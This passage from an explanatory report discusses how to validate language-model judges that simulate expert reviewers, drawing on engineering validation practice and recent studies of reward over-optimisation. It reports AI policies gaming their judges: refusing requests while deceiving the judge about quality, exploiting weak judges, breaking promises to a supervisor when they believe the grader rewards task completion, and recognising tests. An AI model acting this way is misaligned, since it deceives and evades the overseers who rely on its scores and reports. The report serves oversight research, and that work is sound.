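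| Level | NASA's requirement | Equivalent for the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Insufficient evidence | No clear account of what the judge should predict |
| 1 | A clear problem and an adequate conceptual model | A written account of how the experts judge plans and what the verdicts are for |
| 2 | Some important outputs match a similar system, at points within the domain of operation | The judge matches experts at another laboratory on some relevant plans |
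| 3 | All important outputs match the real system in a representative environment, at points spanning much of the domain | The judge matches the laboratory's own experts in a realistic trial, on most kinds of plan |
| 4 | All outputs match the real system in its operating environment, at points spanning the whole domain | The judge matches the experts in their normal work, on every kind of plan it will assess |

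NASA gives no partial credit within a level. A more detailed simulation can serve as the referent only if it has itself reached that level.

A favourable comparison requires at least that the uncertainty ranges of the simulation and the referent overlap. With little data, this requirement is too easy to meet. If the experts accept five of ten plans and the simulated judge accepts eight, the 95% confidence intervals are about 24% to 76% and 49% to 94%, which overlap substantially. The laboratory therefore needs a stricter criterion, and NASA expects users to define one.

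Random sampling alone is unlikely to reach Level 4. If 20 of the 20,000 plans involve a dangerous procedure, a random sample of 400 has about a two-in-three chance of containing none of them. The laboratory has to look for such plans deliberately.

If a simulation of a wing is accurate at 200 and 300 miles per hour, engineers often have good reason to trust it at 250. But nothing similar guarantees that a simulated judge will be right about a plan that combines features of two others it judged correctly.

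### The Crater model and the loss of Columbia

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes how engineers used a model far outside the conditions it had been validated for. About 82 seconds after the space shuttle Columbia launched in January 2003, a piece of insulating foam came off its fuel tank and hit the left wing. Engineers used the model to try to estimate the damage while the shuttle was in orbit. On 1 February, during re-entry, hot air entered the wing through a hole in its leading edge. The shuttle broke up, killing all seven astronauts.

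To estimate the damage to the heat-resistant tiles, Boeing's analysts used a formula called Crater, which engineers had adapted from a 1966 equation for the impact of tiny meteoroids:

p = 0.0195 · (L/d)^0.45 · d · ρ_P^0.27 · (V − V*)^(2/3) / (S_T^(1/4) · ρ_T^(1/6)).

Here p is the damage depth; L, d and ρ_P are the foam's length, diameter and density; V is the foam's impact speed and V* is the speed needed to break the tile's coating; and S_T and ρ_T are the tile's strength and density. The constant 0.0195 came from experiments.

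Those experiments used projectiles of at most 3 cubic inches. The Board's best estimate of the foam's volume was 1,200 cubic inches, 400 times as large, and at the time the analysts thought it might be 640 times as large. The foam's speed, density and ratio of length to diameter were all within Crater's range, but its size alone put it outside the domain of validation.

The formula still predicted that, all else equal, a projectile of the same shape with 400 times the volume would penetrate about 7.4 times as deep, because p is proportional to d. No test had shown whether this held for such large pieces.

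Crater predicted damage deeper than the tile itself, which would have exposed the shuttle's aluminium frame to the heat of re-entry. The analysts discounted this result because Crater had overestimated the depth of damage in tests with small projectiles, and because its formula ignored a stronger layer at the bottom of each tile. They concluded that the foam had probably not gone through. But they knew Crater to overestimate damage only for small projectiles. Its precision outside its validated limits was unknown, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board.

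The fatal hole was in the wing's leading edge, which has panels of reinforced carbon instead of tiles. The analysts assessed these panels with a similar formula, based on tests with ice in 1984. It indicated that an object striking at more than 15 degrees would penetrate, and in one of their scenarios the foam struck at 21 degrees. They reasoned that foam would not penetrate at that angle because it is less dense than ice. Some engineers were uncomfortable with this, but nobody analysed it further.

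The warnings also became weaker as the results reached more senior managers. The analysts told a mid-level manager that the foam was far larger than anything in the test data, but their slide had a heading about the test data's "conservatism" and mentioned the difference in size only at the bottom. When the manager briefed the senior team, he mentioned uncertainty about the foam's size and where it had struck, but not that Crater was being used outside its tested range.

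The laboratory could make the same mistake with a known bias. Suppose the simulated judge often rated safe experiments as dangerous in tests on ordinary plans. If it then flags a kind of experiment that the tests didn't include, the laboratory can't dismiss the warning as overcaution, because it has measured the judge's overcaution only on ordinary plans.

### Mapping a domain for text

The Board could list Crater's tested range for each variable because projectiles have a size, a speed and a density. Text has no such natural variables, so the laboratory has to choose some, and any choice leaves something out.

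Topic is a useful but incomplete guide to where a simulation can be trusted. A judge may know biology well and materials science badly, but two biology plans can differ more than a biology plan and a chemistry plan do, for instance if one biology plan has an obvious flaw and the other a subtle one.

**Length** is easy to measure and may affect how well a judge keeps track of an argument, but it carries no information about the content. A short plan that depends on an unstated assumption can be harder to judge than a long one that explains everything.

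**Difficulty** is closer to what matters, but somebody has to rate it. The laboratory shouldn't just ask a language model to do so. In *Toward Trustworthy Difficulty Assessments* (2025), GPT-4o labelled 83% of truly hard programming problems as easy. In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025), Lugoloobi and Russell instead trained linear probes, which predict a property from a weighted sum of a model's internal activations, on 60 language models. On problems from American mathematics competitions, the probes' estimates correlated at about 0.88 with difficulty measured on people. Difficulty measured by models' own success rates was harder to read from the activations, and in one training run the probes' estimates of it got worse as the model improved.

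The laboratory could therefore ask experts to rate the difficulty of a few hundred plans and train a probe to estimate difficulty for the rest. It would probably need a new probe for each model, since *The LLM Already Knows* (2025) reports that a method for estimating difficulty from one model's internal representations did notably worse on other models. The experts should rate how hard each plan is to judge, which can differ from how hard it was to write.

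**Author model** matters because, as earlier evidence showed, language-model judges favour the work of models similar to themselves. But a model's name is only a rough guide to what it writes, because the same model can write very different plans when its instructions change, and further training can change its output while the name stays the same.

**Distance in a model's internal representation** avoids having to name the axes. A language model can convert each plan into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that plans with similar content get similar lists. Researchers often compare two embeddings a and b by their cosine similarity,

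cos(a, b) = Σ a_i b_i / √(Σ a_i² · Σ b_i²),

which is 1 if they point in the same direction. The laboratory could send a plan to an expert if it isn't close to any of the 400 tested ones. This would detect an unfamiliar subject or style, but closeness is weak evidence of safety. Deleting the control group from a plan may change one sentence in fifty and barely move its embedding, although it ruins the experiment. Embeddings can also respond to the wrong features. Hansen (2026), in *Validating Large Language Model Annotations*, a US Federal Reserve working paper, gives the example of a sentence about an "aggressive" strategy that successfully "reduced" a company's taxes. A simple embedding might place it near a report of falling share prices because the individual words sound negative.

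Whichever axes the laboratory chooses, it can divide the plans into **strata** and measure the judge's error rate in each. The number of strata grows quickly. Three topics, three levels of difficulty, two lengths and two author models make 36 combinations, with about 11 of the 400 plans in each. Even if the judge made no mistakes on 11 plans, its true error rate on plans of that kind could be as high as 24% (the upper limit with 95% confidence). To show with the same confidence that the error rate in a stratum is below 1%, the laboratory would need about 300 plans from that stratum, all judged correctly. It therefore has to pick a few strata where errors would do the most harm. Even within those strata, the judge could have a low average error rate and still be wrong nearly every time on a rare kind of plan.

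### Where people can't give reliable verdicts

With enough time and money, the laboratory could fill most gaps in such a map by asking its experts for more verdicts. This doesn't work for plans that are too difficult for the experts to understand. They can still accept or reject such a plan, and the laboratory can still check whether the simulated judge predicts their decision, but the decision would be a guess, so predicting it accurately is of little use. The laboratory wants the verdict the experts would give if they understood the plan, which nobody can observe.

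The central difficulty in validating simulated judges for scalable oversight is that they are most needed where people can't judge reliably, and in those cases there is nothing suitable to compare them with. Researchers have several partial solutions.

### Sandwiching

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) develops sandwiching, a method Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. Non-experts then try to get reliable results from the model without help from experts or anything experts have written. When the non-experts are satisfied, the experts check whether they succeeded. If not, the researchers revise the method and try again. The aim is to find methods that work on the first attempt, so that people can eventually use them on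 tasks that have no experts.

In Cotra's example, people with no medical training try to make a language model give only sound medical advice. They might accept only answers that the model gives consistently and for consistent reasons. Doctors then assess the result.

The experiment by Bowman and colleagues was simpler. Participants could only chat with the model, not retrain it, and existing answer keys replaced the experts. One group answered exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, and another had five minutes per question to answer questions about stories of about 5,000 words. People with the model's help scored about 10 percentage points higher than the model alone and up to 36 points higher than they had without help. Each group had five members, and the researchers excluded one from each who did better unaided than the model. Whether a task suits sandwiching therefore depends on who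 takes part.

The laboratory could use the same design to test its validation method. It would treat graduate students as the target humans and develop a simulated judge using only their verdicts on plans they understand. It would then use the method, such as extrapolating from easier plans, to predict how well the judge does on plans too hard for the students. The experts, who understand those plans, could check the prediction. A correct prediction would be evidence for the method, but the step from plans students understand to plans only experts understand may not resemble the step to plans no one understands.

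Later studies, including the debate experiments by Khan and colleagues and by Kenton and colleagues, used a weak language model in place of the non-experts. This makes experiments much cheaper, but the weak model is then a simulated judge that needs validating. Suitable tasks also become harder to find as models improve. A current model would no longer score between ordinary people and experts on most of MMLU.

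### Solutions with known flaws

People can sometimes know that work contains a flaw most experts would miss, because they put it there or because several specialists studied the work at length. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) assembled solutions to difficult problems, with the errors marked by experts. They tested whether language models could tell correct solutions from flawed ones and say what was wrong. The table gives F1 scores for detection (1 is perfect) and the share of flaws that the models correctly identified. The best model may differ between columns.

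| Material | Detection, best model | Detection, experts | Naming the flaw, best model | Naming the flaw, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions | 0.94 | 0.55 | 80% | 34% |
| Surgery, by sentence | 0.94 | 0.94 | 82% | 85% |
| Lojban translation, by sentence | 0.90 | 0.92 | 87% | 87% |
| Arguments about whether code works | 0.97 | 0.89 | 77% | 60% |
| Arguments about code that are right for the wrong reason | – | – | 40% | 26% |

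The experts' score on the medical exam questions comes from one clinician, although several had helped establish the right answers. If the clinician named 34% of the flaws and the model named 80%, then on at least 46% of the flawed solutions one of them named the flaw and the other didn't. So although the model reviews these solutions well, it simulates that clinician poorly.

Asking a judge to identify the flaw in a solution is a stricter test than asking only for a verdict. On a set of science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini at detecting flawed solutions, but worse at identifying the flaw. A judge that rejects bad work for irrelevant reasons may stop rejecting it when those reasons no longer apply. Researchers can also use marked flaws to help explain why a debate judge's accuracy falls on harder questions. The judge may be making more random mistakes, or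 the debaters may be misleading it more often. Checking whether the debaters point to the real flaws can distinguish these explanations.

Models or experts deliberately wrote many of the flaws in these datasets, and Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that a deceptive model might make different ones. They also used a language model to decide whether two descriptions of a flaw matched, so the scores depend on that model's accuracy. Like the SmartVault operator's tests, the method can't cover flaws that nobody has thought of.

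### From easy cases to hard ones

The laboratory will eventually have to rely on the judge for plans that the experts cannot assess. It can first check how well the judge generalizes to harder plans by tuning it only on plans that the experts find easy, then testing it on plans that they find difficult but can still assess with enough time. If the judge's agreement with the experts stays high as the plans get harder, that is some reason to expect it to stay high on plans slightly harder than those tested.

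The available evidence is discouraging. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) sorted the questions in six benchmarks into ten levels of difficulty, then trained language models on some levels and tested them on others. The training helped less as the gap between the training and test levels grew, whether the models went from easy questions to hard ones or the reverse. The experiment tested question answering, so simulated judges may behave differently, but the laboratory shouldn't assume that they do.

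A drop in the judge's agreement with experts on harder plans is also hard to interpret, because the experts' own verdicts become less consistent. The laboratory should therefore have several experts judge each hard plan independently, and compare the drop in the judge's agreement with the experts to the drop in the experts' agreement with each other.

### Validating smaller judgements

An expert who can't assess a whole plan may be able to answer narrower questions about it, such as whether the sample is large enough or whether a cited paper reports what the plan claims. The laboratory can validate the simulated judge on each type of question separately. *FindTheFlaws* is suitable for this because it includes experts' labels for each sentence of long answers about law, surgery and Lojban. The surgery set alone has 2,282 sentences that the experts considered reliable enough to use.

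But small errors add up. If a verdict depends on ten answers and the judge gets each one right 95% of the time, independently, it gets all ten right only about 60% of the time. At 99% each, it gets all ten right about 90% of the time. If the errors tend to occur together, the judge gets all ten right more often, but when it fails, several answers may be wrong at once, so they can't be used to check each other.

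The laboratory also has to validate the list of questions and the rule for combining the answers. A plan can pass every separate check and still fail because two reasonable steps are incompatible. The experts might find such conflicts in plans they understand, but plans they don't understand may include steps that no question on the list covers.

### A check without human labels

Hansen proposes a test for a language model's labels when reliable human labels aren't available. The model gives a text a label, such as "negative" for a paragraph from a bank's annual report. It then writes many new paragraphs to fit that label. The label passes if these paragraphs are similar enough to the original.

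The measure is the average cosine similarity between the original text y and the N new texts g_i:

τ = (1/N) Σ cos(y, g_i).

To set a threshold for τ, the researcher replaces the original text with one the model wrote to fit the label, and repeats the calculation many times. The label fails if the original text's τ is below the 5th percentile of these values. For the bank's report, τ was 0.623 and the threshold was 0.620, so the label passed.

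This result is meaningful only if two other conditions hold. The model has to label nearly all the texts it wrote for "negative" as negative (at least 90% in the experiments), and the texts it writes for different labels have to be clearly different. These conditions rule out, for example, a model that writes cheerful paragraphs whatever label it gets.

The test identified some poorly defined tasks. All five of Hansen's example texts passed when the model labelled them on a three-point scale from positive to negative, but two failed on a five-point scale because the model couldn't consistently distinguish "mostly negative" from the neighbouring labels. Three of the five failed when the model had to classify them as clear or vague.

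Hansen also compared the test with human labels on two sets of 100 sentences from financial news. Between 68% and 82% of the model's labels passed the test, and between 65% and 92% matched the human labels. Whenever the model's label differed from the human one, the human label was "neutral". In these cases, about half of the model's "positive" labels and all of its "negative" labels passed. Hansen suggests that the model had detected economic implications that people missed. That may be a good result for an economist, but a simulation of those people should have produced "neutral", so the test passed labels that were wrong for that purpose.

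A more basic weakness is that the test can't detect a model whose errors in labelling and writing cancel out. Hansen notes this but considers such cases highly unlikely. They seem more likely for a simulated judge, because the same model does both the labelling and the writing. Suppose the judge mistakes confident prose for sound science. It will accept a confident but unsound plan, write confident plans when asked for acceptable ones, and write hesitant plans when asked for unacceptable ones. The judge will then pass all three parts of the test. Passing shows that a model uses its labels consistently, but not that it uses them as the experts do. The test is most useful for rejecting bad judges before anyone pays for expert verdicts.

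### Extrapolating the error

Engineers also have to make predictions for conditions they can't test. Easterling (2003), in *Statistical Foundations for Model Validation*, includes a paper with James Berger that describes the task as building an "inference bridge" from the tests to the application. If the gap is too wide, there are several ways to narrow it, and most have an equivalent for the laboratory:

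- Engineers can test in conditions closer to the application. The laboratory could give a team of experts a month to study each of a few very difficult plans.
- They can redesign the system to avoid effects that are hard to model. The laboratory could require every plan to include a small pilot experiment whose result is easy to check.
- They can replace a doubtful part of the model with a simple, cautious one. The laboratory could automatically reject any plan that uses a method its experts don't understand.
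- They can persuade the customer to change the requirements. The laboratory could use the judge only to discard plans, and leave approvals to people.

When a gap remains, engineers can estimate the simulation's error where they have data and extrapolate the error along with the prediction. Choudhary, Voyles and colleagues did this in *Probability Bounds Analysis Applied to the Sandia Verification and Validation Challenge Problem* (2016) for an imaginary company with 450 storage tanks and test data from only six. They had to determine whether the stress in a tank's wall had less than a 0.1% chance of exceeding the metal's strength.

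They used a modified area metric, which separates the two directions of error. The area where measurements are higher than the simulation's predictions is d⁺, and the area where they are lower is d⁻. With a safety factor c that shrinks as the number of measurements grows, the prediction F becomes a range from

F + ((1 − c)/2)·d⁺ − ((1 + c)/2)·d⁻

to

F + ((1 + c)/2)·d⁺ − ((1 − c)/2)·d⁻.

If c is 1, the range runs from F − d⁻ to F + d⁺. For the laboratory's judge, which accepts 80% of plans when the experts accept 70%, d⁻ is 0.10 and d⁺ is 0. For 400 measurements, the rule gives a safety factor of about 1.7, so the range is about 67% to 83%. The original metric gives a range of 70% to 90%.

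For the tanks, nearly all the error was in one direction, and the correction extended the range of predicted stress by about 1,900 pounds per square inch at the bottom and 4,100 at the top. After allowing for other uncertainties, Choudhary and colleagues put the chance of failure between 0 and 0.34%. They judged the tanks unsafe because that chance could exceed the limit.

Part of this calculation extrapolated from tests at about 64 pounds per square inch to an operating pressure of 73.5. This is reasonable because the same laws of elasticity apply at both pressures. The simulation's errors come from known simplifications, such as leaving out the tank's rounded ends, and engineers have physical reasons to expect those errors to change gradually with pressure.

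The laboratory can do the same calculation with its 400 plans. Suppose it divides them into four equal groups by difficulty and finds that the average discrepancies between human and simulated verdicts, from easiest to hardest, are −0.04, −0.07, −0.12 and −0.17. A straight line through these points predicts −0.21 for a fifth group that is too hard for the experts, with a 95% confidence interval of about −0.31 to −0.11. But the interval assumes that the trend stays linear, and it may not. People who can no longer follow a plan's method may start relying on something else, such as how confident the author sounds. The discrepancy could then jump, or even change sign, just beyond the hardest group in which it can be measured.

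Several things could partly substitute for physical law. One is logic, which guarantees that a mathematical proof is valid if every step is, so verdicts on single steps support a verdict on the whole proof. Few questions in a research plan have this structure. Psychologists have also found regularities such as anchoring, which might predict the direction of people's errors on new material, but these are average tendencies that vary with the setting. The most promising candidate is probably a tested account of how the experts judge. If removing a refutable hypothesis from a plan lowers the acceptance rate by a similar amount in every subject and at every level of difficulty tested, the laboratory has some reason to expect the same at the next level of difficulty. The account would still fail if the experts began to judge differently.

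If no bridge is convincing, Easterling and Berger's last resort is quantified informed opinion. Engineers who have never seen an error above 20% in a wide variety of tests might double that limit to 40% for an unfamiliar application. The factor of two comes from their judgement, so its credibility depends on their experience and reputation. The laboratory's largest average discrepancy was 0.17, which doubles to 0.34. If the judge accepted 80% of the hardest plans, the laboratory could say only that properly informed experts would accept between 46% and 100% of them. That range is too wide to justify approving such plans without further review.

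## What happens when an AI is trained against a simulated judge

When a simulated judge supplies a policy's reward, training makes whatever the judge overrates more common. Errors in an engineer's stress model, by contrast, don't change the weather or traffic a bridge faces. If the laboratory rewards its plan-writing model with the judge's verdicts, the new plans will drift outside the domain where the judge was validated and towards the kinds of plans it overrates. Over-optimisation is training that continues until the judge's scores rise while the human ratings they are meant to predict fall.

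### Selecting on a flawed score

Part of the problem appears without any training, as soon as somebody picks plans by their scores. Let a plan's score s be its true quality q plus an independent error e that averages zero, with both q and e normally distributed. The average quality of plans with a given score is then

μ + (s − μ) · Var(q) / (Var(q) + Var(e)),

where μ is the average quality of all plans. If the two variances are equal, the fraction is one half, so only half of the apparent gain is real. For instance, let the average be 50 and both standard deviations 10. The highest-scoring of 100 plans will score about 85 on average, but its true quality will be only about 68.

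This judge would cause little concern in ordinary validation, because its average error is zero and its scores correlate at 0.71 with true quality. The errors become a bias only once the laboratory selects on them.

In this simple case, stronger selection still improves the plans, but by less than their scores rise. Quality can fall only if the errors get worse in unusual plans. Suppose that adding x pages of detail to a short plan improves its quality by 4x − x² points, but the judge, which has seen only short plans, scores the improvement at 4x. With half an extra page, the judge overestimates the improvement by a quarter of a point. With two extra pages, quality peaks at 4 points above the original plan, while the score has risen by 8. With four, quality is back to its original level, and the score has risen by 16.

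Rare errors are also dangerous, and a random test of 400 plans can easily miss them. If one plan in 2,000 has a feature that makes the judge give it full marks regardless of quality, the highest-scoring of 20,000 plans will almost certainly have that feature, and training could make it common.

### Reward and distance

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how this happens in language models. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models to predict its preference labels, optimised policies against those, and tracked how the gold model scored the policies' outputs.

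They used two kinds of optimisation. In best-of-n, the policy writes n answers and the small model picks one. In reinforcement learning, the policy itself changes. In both cases, they measured how far the policy had moved by the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) from the optimised policy's outputs to the original policy's. For best-of-n, this is log n − (n − 1)/n. With d = √KL, the gold score followed

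R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

The best-of-n curve has the same shape as the curve in the example of the extra pages. It peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues attribute the β term mostly to the small model's failures on outputs unlike its training data. They chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

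Larger reward models and more training data reduced the damage, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Penalising the policy for moving away from its starting point had much the same effect as stopping earlier. The formulas also predict that the final score would rise by βd log k if developers covered the distance d in k equal stages and trained a new reward model for each.

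These experiments used models from the GPT-3 generation, which couldn't deliberately manipulate a judge, and Gao and colleagues warn that the formulas may fail for models that can. The gold model also had no human intention behind it, so the experiments don't cover cases where raters' choices differ from what they want.

A laboratory that uses real experts can't see the gold curve, so it needs another way to decide how far to optimize. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the distance at which quality peaks must depend on the number of human comparisons used to learn the reward, and considers how to set the limit from that number.

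### Agreement before training

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a judge that agrees closely enough with the human it simulates is safe to train against. They used a large language model, gpt-oss-120b, in place of the human, trained smaller judges to imitate its scores, and then trained policies against those judges.

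A 14-billion-parameter judge that scored without reasoning first reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.88 with the large model. Policies trained against it still ended up with nearly perfect scores from the judge while their scores from the large model fell. The same happened sooner with smaller judges of this kind. A 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned before scoring had a slightly lower alpha of 0.86, but policies trained against it earned high scores from the large model too.

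When the researchers read the outputs, they found that one of these seemingly successful policies had learned to write answers that refused the user's request and deceived the judge about their quality. The answers also deceived the large model, even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to prevent this. The policy beat the baseline about 90% of the time on a creative-writing benchmark judged by a different model, GPT-4.1. A stronger language model is therefore not a safe standard for validating a judge used in training, because a policy can learn to produce outputs that fool both.

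Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class policy on mathematics, where a judge's verdicts can be compared with correct answers. The judge was a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The policy's reward kept rising, while its accuracy peaked and then fell, and the judge got worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. When the researchers weakened the judge further, the policy exploited it sooner. They could see the peak only because they had the correct answers, and they note that developers without such answers can't tell when to stop training.

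Training a critic alongside the policy to argue against each solution kept the judge's performance stable for much longer. Peak accuracy rose from 72.6% to 74.7%, compared with 77.3% for a policy trained on the correct answers, so the critic recovered about 45% of the gap. But the critic could exploit the judge too. In early experiments without a word limit, it won on almost every problem by writing at length. Kenton and colleagues think training with debate will probably have this result unless developers restrict the players.

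*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, October 2026) examines whether the speed and extent to which a policy exploits its judge depend on the judge itself or on the gap in ability between the two. The study trained two small policies on school mathematics problems, in 12 pairings with judges that saw the solution but not the correct answer. The table shows six pairings with the smaller policy, whose accuracy on new problems started at 33%. AUC is the probability that the judge, before training, scores a random correct solution above a random incorrect one.

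| Judge | AUC | Solutions accepted, before and after | Accuracy after | Fooled fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 0.89 | 47% → 58% | 33% | 0.37 |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 0.84 | 57% → 91% | 25% | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.84 | 60% → 88% | 30% | 0.67 |
| OLMo 2, 7B | 0.83 | 59% → 94% | 21% | 0.85 |
| OLMo 2, 1B | 0.76 | 62% → 100% | 2% | 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 0.74 | 68% → 100% | 9% | 0.98 |

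The fooled fraction compares the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepts late in training, f, with the share it accepted at the start, f₀:

h = (f − f₀) / (1 − f₀).

The laboratory's judge initially accepts 47% of the plans that the experts would reject. A fooled fraction of 0.4 would raise that to 68%, and a fraction of 0.98 would raise it to 99%.

Acceptance rose in all 11 pairings where Wang recorded it, but average accuracy did not rise by more than 4 percentage points in any of the 12 pairings. As a control, Wang rewarded the policies for correct answers instead. The larger policy then gained 5.4 points, so the judge's rewards had limited its accuracy. The smaller policy did not clearly improve even in the control.

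Judges with a higher AUC generally ended with a lower fooled fraction (rank correlation −0.69), and within each family the larger judge did better. Size alone predicted the fooled fraction poorly, since the three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters ranged from 0.37 to 0.85. AUC was also an imperfect predictor. Two judges of the larger policy started with AUCs near 0.70, but one ended with a fooled fraction of 0.80 and the other with 0.98.

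Wang specified two comparisons in advance to test whether a judge's advantage over its policy determines how quickly it is exploited, and both went against that idea. In one, the judge with the larger advantage was exploited 3.5 times sooner. But twelve pairings are too few to settle the question, only one judge was smaller than its policy, and all the judges answered without reasoning. Choosing a stronger judge is sensible, but these studies don't establish an AUC or agreement level that makes a judge safe to train against.

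### Fresh feedback during training

If training the policy keeps exposing new errors in the judge, developers can keep correcting it. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) studies how much expert feedback this takes. It assumes that experts can judge each output well but have time to judge only a few, which is the laboratory's situation.

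One of their two tasks also resembles the laboratory's. In it, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 1,000-word plans for the best first experiment on a given alignment research proposal, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert. The task used about 300 proposals for training and 60 for testing. In the other task, the small open model Qwen3-8B wrote 1,000-word short stories, with Claude Opus 4.1 as the expert. In both tasks, the stand-in judge was a copy of the model being trained.

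They first trained each policy directly on the expert's scores, using on the order of 100,000. This raised the expert's average score by 39 points out of 100 for stories and 18 for experiment plans. They treated these gains as the maximum and reported what share of them each method using fewer expert scores achieved.

Training against the uncorrected stand-in recovered 8% of the gap for stories (about 3 points) and 39% for experiment plans (about 7 points). These figures were measured at the peak of the expert's score, which began to fall within a few hundred training steps. Ye and Benton found the peak by having the expert score saved versions of the policy, and a laboratory that kept training past it would have done worse.

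Their remedy is a loop:

1. Train the policy against the stand-in.
2. Stop when the expert's scores start to fall, or after a fixed number of steps.
3. Have the expert review outputs from the current policy, with written comments as well as scores.
4. Update the stand-in using these reviews, and resume training.

The stand-in for the expert was updated in two ways. The first changes only its instructions, by adding a marking guide or examples of the expert's reviews. The second, fine-tuning, changes its parameters so that it reproduces the expert's reviews.

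| Stand-in | Short stories | Experiment plans |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 8% | 39% |
| Updated instructions | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert reviews | Up to 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning | About 80% with up to 20 times fewer, or 100% with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

Giving the stand-in new instructions helped with stories, but for experiment plans it worked no better than leaving the stand-in uncorrected. The new instructions also stopped working as training went on. For stories, further rounds after the first correction brought little improvement, and updated instructions generally failed to restore the stand-in's initial agreement with the expert.

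Fine-tuning worked much better, but it needed more data. For stories, the version with the least data used 3,000 reviews at the start and 1,500 more in each round. Training on only a few reviews made the stand-in agree with the expert less than before. The written comments also mattered. A stand-in trained on scores alone stopped being useful within 200 steps in every round, even with as much data as the version that used the most.

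Another experiment shows why the reviews have to cover current outputs. Ye and Benton restarted the story-writing policy's training, using the fine-tuned stand-ins from different rounds. The stand-in trained only on reviews of the original policy's stories didn't recover the full gap, but those from the second and third rounds did. All the stand-ins agreed with the expert about equally well on the original policy's stories, so a test on those stories would have missed this difference.

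The "expert" in these experiments was a language model. Its scores were somewhat inconsistent, with a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points when it scored the same story repeatedly, but people may be harder to imitate. The gap is also measured by that model's scores, so even when 100% of it is recovered, some of the improvement may be in features the model overrates. The study covers two tasks, with only one or two training runs for each method.

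### Advantage correlation

To compare stand-ins, Ye and Benton measured agreement in a way that matches how training uses the scores. Their reinforcement learning method has the policy write several answers to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The difference between an answer's score and that average is its advantage, A. Advantage correlation is the correlation between the expert's advantages and the judge's, calculated for each prompt x and then averaged over prompts:

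ρ = E_x[ E_y(A_expert · A_judge) / (σ(A_expert) · σ(A_judge)) ].

Here σ is the standard deviation over the answers y to one prompt.

An ordinary correlation across all the answers can be misleading. Suppose the plan-writing model produces two plans for each of two research questions:

| Question and plan | Expert's score | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| First question, plan A | 80 | 75 |
| First question, plan B | 70 | 85 |
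| Second question, plan A | 30 | 25 |
| Second question, plan B | 20 | 35 |

The ordinary correlation is 0.92, because both the expert and the judge give higher scores to the plans for the first question. The advantage correlation is −1, because for each question the judge gives the higher score to the plan that the expert considers worse. Training on the judge's scores would therefore make the plans worse.

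The measure also has a theoretical basis. If a small training step changes each answer's probability in proportion to its current probability and the judge's advantage, the expert's average score changes by about

ΔJ = η · E[R_expert · A_judge],

where η is the size of the step and R_expert is the expert's score. The change is positive if answers with a high advantage from the judge also tend to score well with the expert.

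In practice, a positive correlation was necessary reassurance, but it did not guarantee that the expert's score would improve. Among stand-ins built in a similar way, those with higher correlations usually gave better results. However, the correlation fell during training, and the expert's score sometimes fell while the correlation was still positive. The approximation mostly predicted improvement even when the policy was getting worse, perhaps because faults such as incoherence or excessive length can appear suddenly.

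Measuring the correlation well takes around 1,000 expert scores. Ye and Benton used 960 for experiment plans, 16 for each of 60 proposals. The laboratory's 400 verdicts are too few, and they are of little use for this if each plan answers a different question.

### Learning what the grader wants

A policy can exploit a judge without representing it, if training reinforces whatever the judge overrates. A more capable policy may learn to work out what the judge rewards and aim for that. As long as the judge rewards what the developers want, the two kinds of policy behave identically, so testing their outputs won't distinguish them.

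Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues separated them in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) by changing what models believed about the grader. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents which stated that the grader wanted one thing and OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite. They trained a second copy on the same documents with the preferences swapped. If the copies' behavior then differs in the direction of what each was told the grader wanted, the model is following the grader.

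They applied this to saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run focused on capabilities, with no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool, but could then finish its task only by using it. The table shows how often the model broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Told that the grader rewards finishing the task | Told that the grader rewards honesty |
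|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. As training went on, the models also sided with the grader more on harmless choices of programming style, while their choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little. Training that directly rewarded cheating had a similar effect on another model, gpt-oss-120b. On one choice of style, its average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 points.

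The evidence about o3 comes from a single training run and mostly short programming tasks. Højmark and colleagues also had to refine the method extensively before it worked reliably. Still, the late version's 9% suggests that reassuring test results can mislead. A laboratory that saw only that figure would conclude that the model keeps its promises, when it mostly kept them because it believed the grader rewarded honesty.

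### When a model recognises a test

Højmark and colleagues changed the models' beliefs through training partly because a model may treat a preference stated in its prompt as a test. In their examples, models reasoned that a conflict between the grader and the user was a trap, and then sided with the user.

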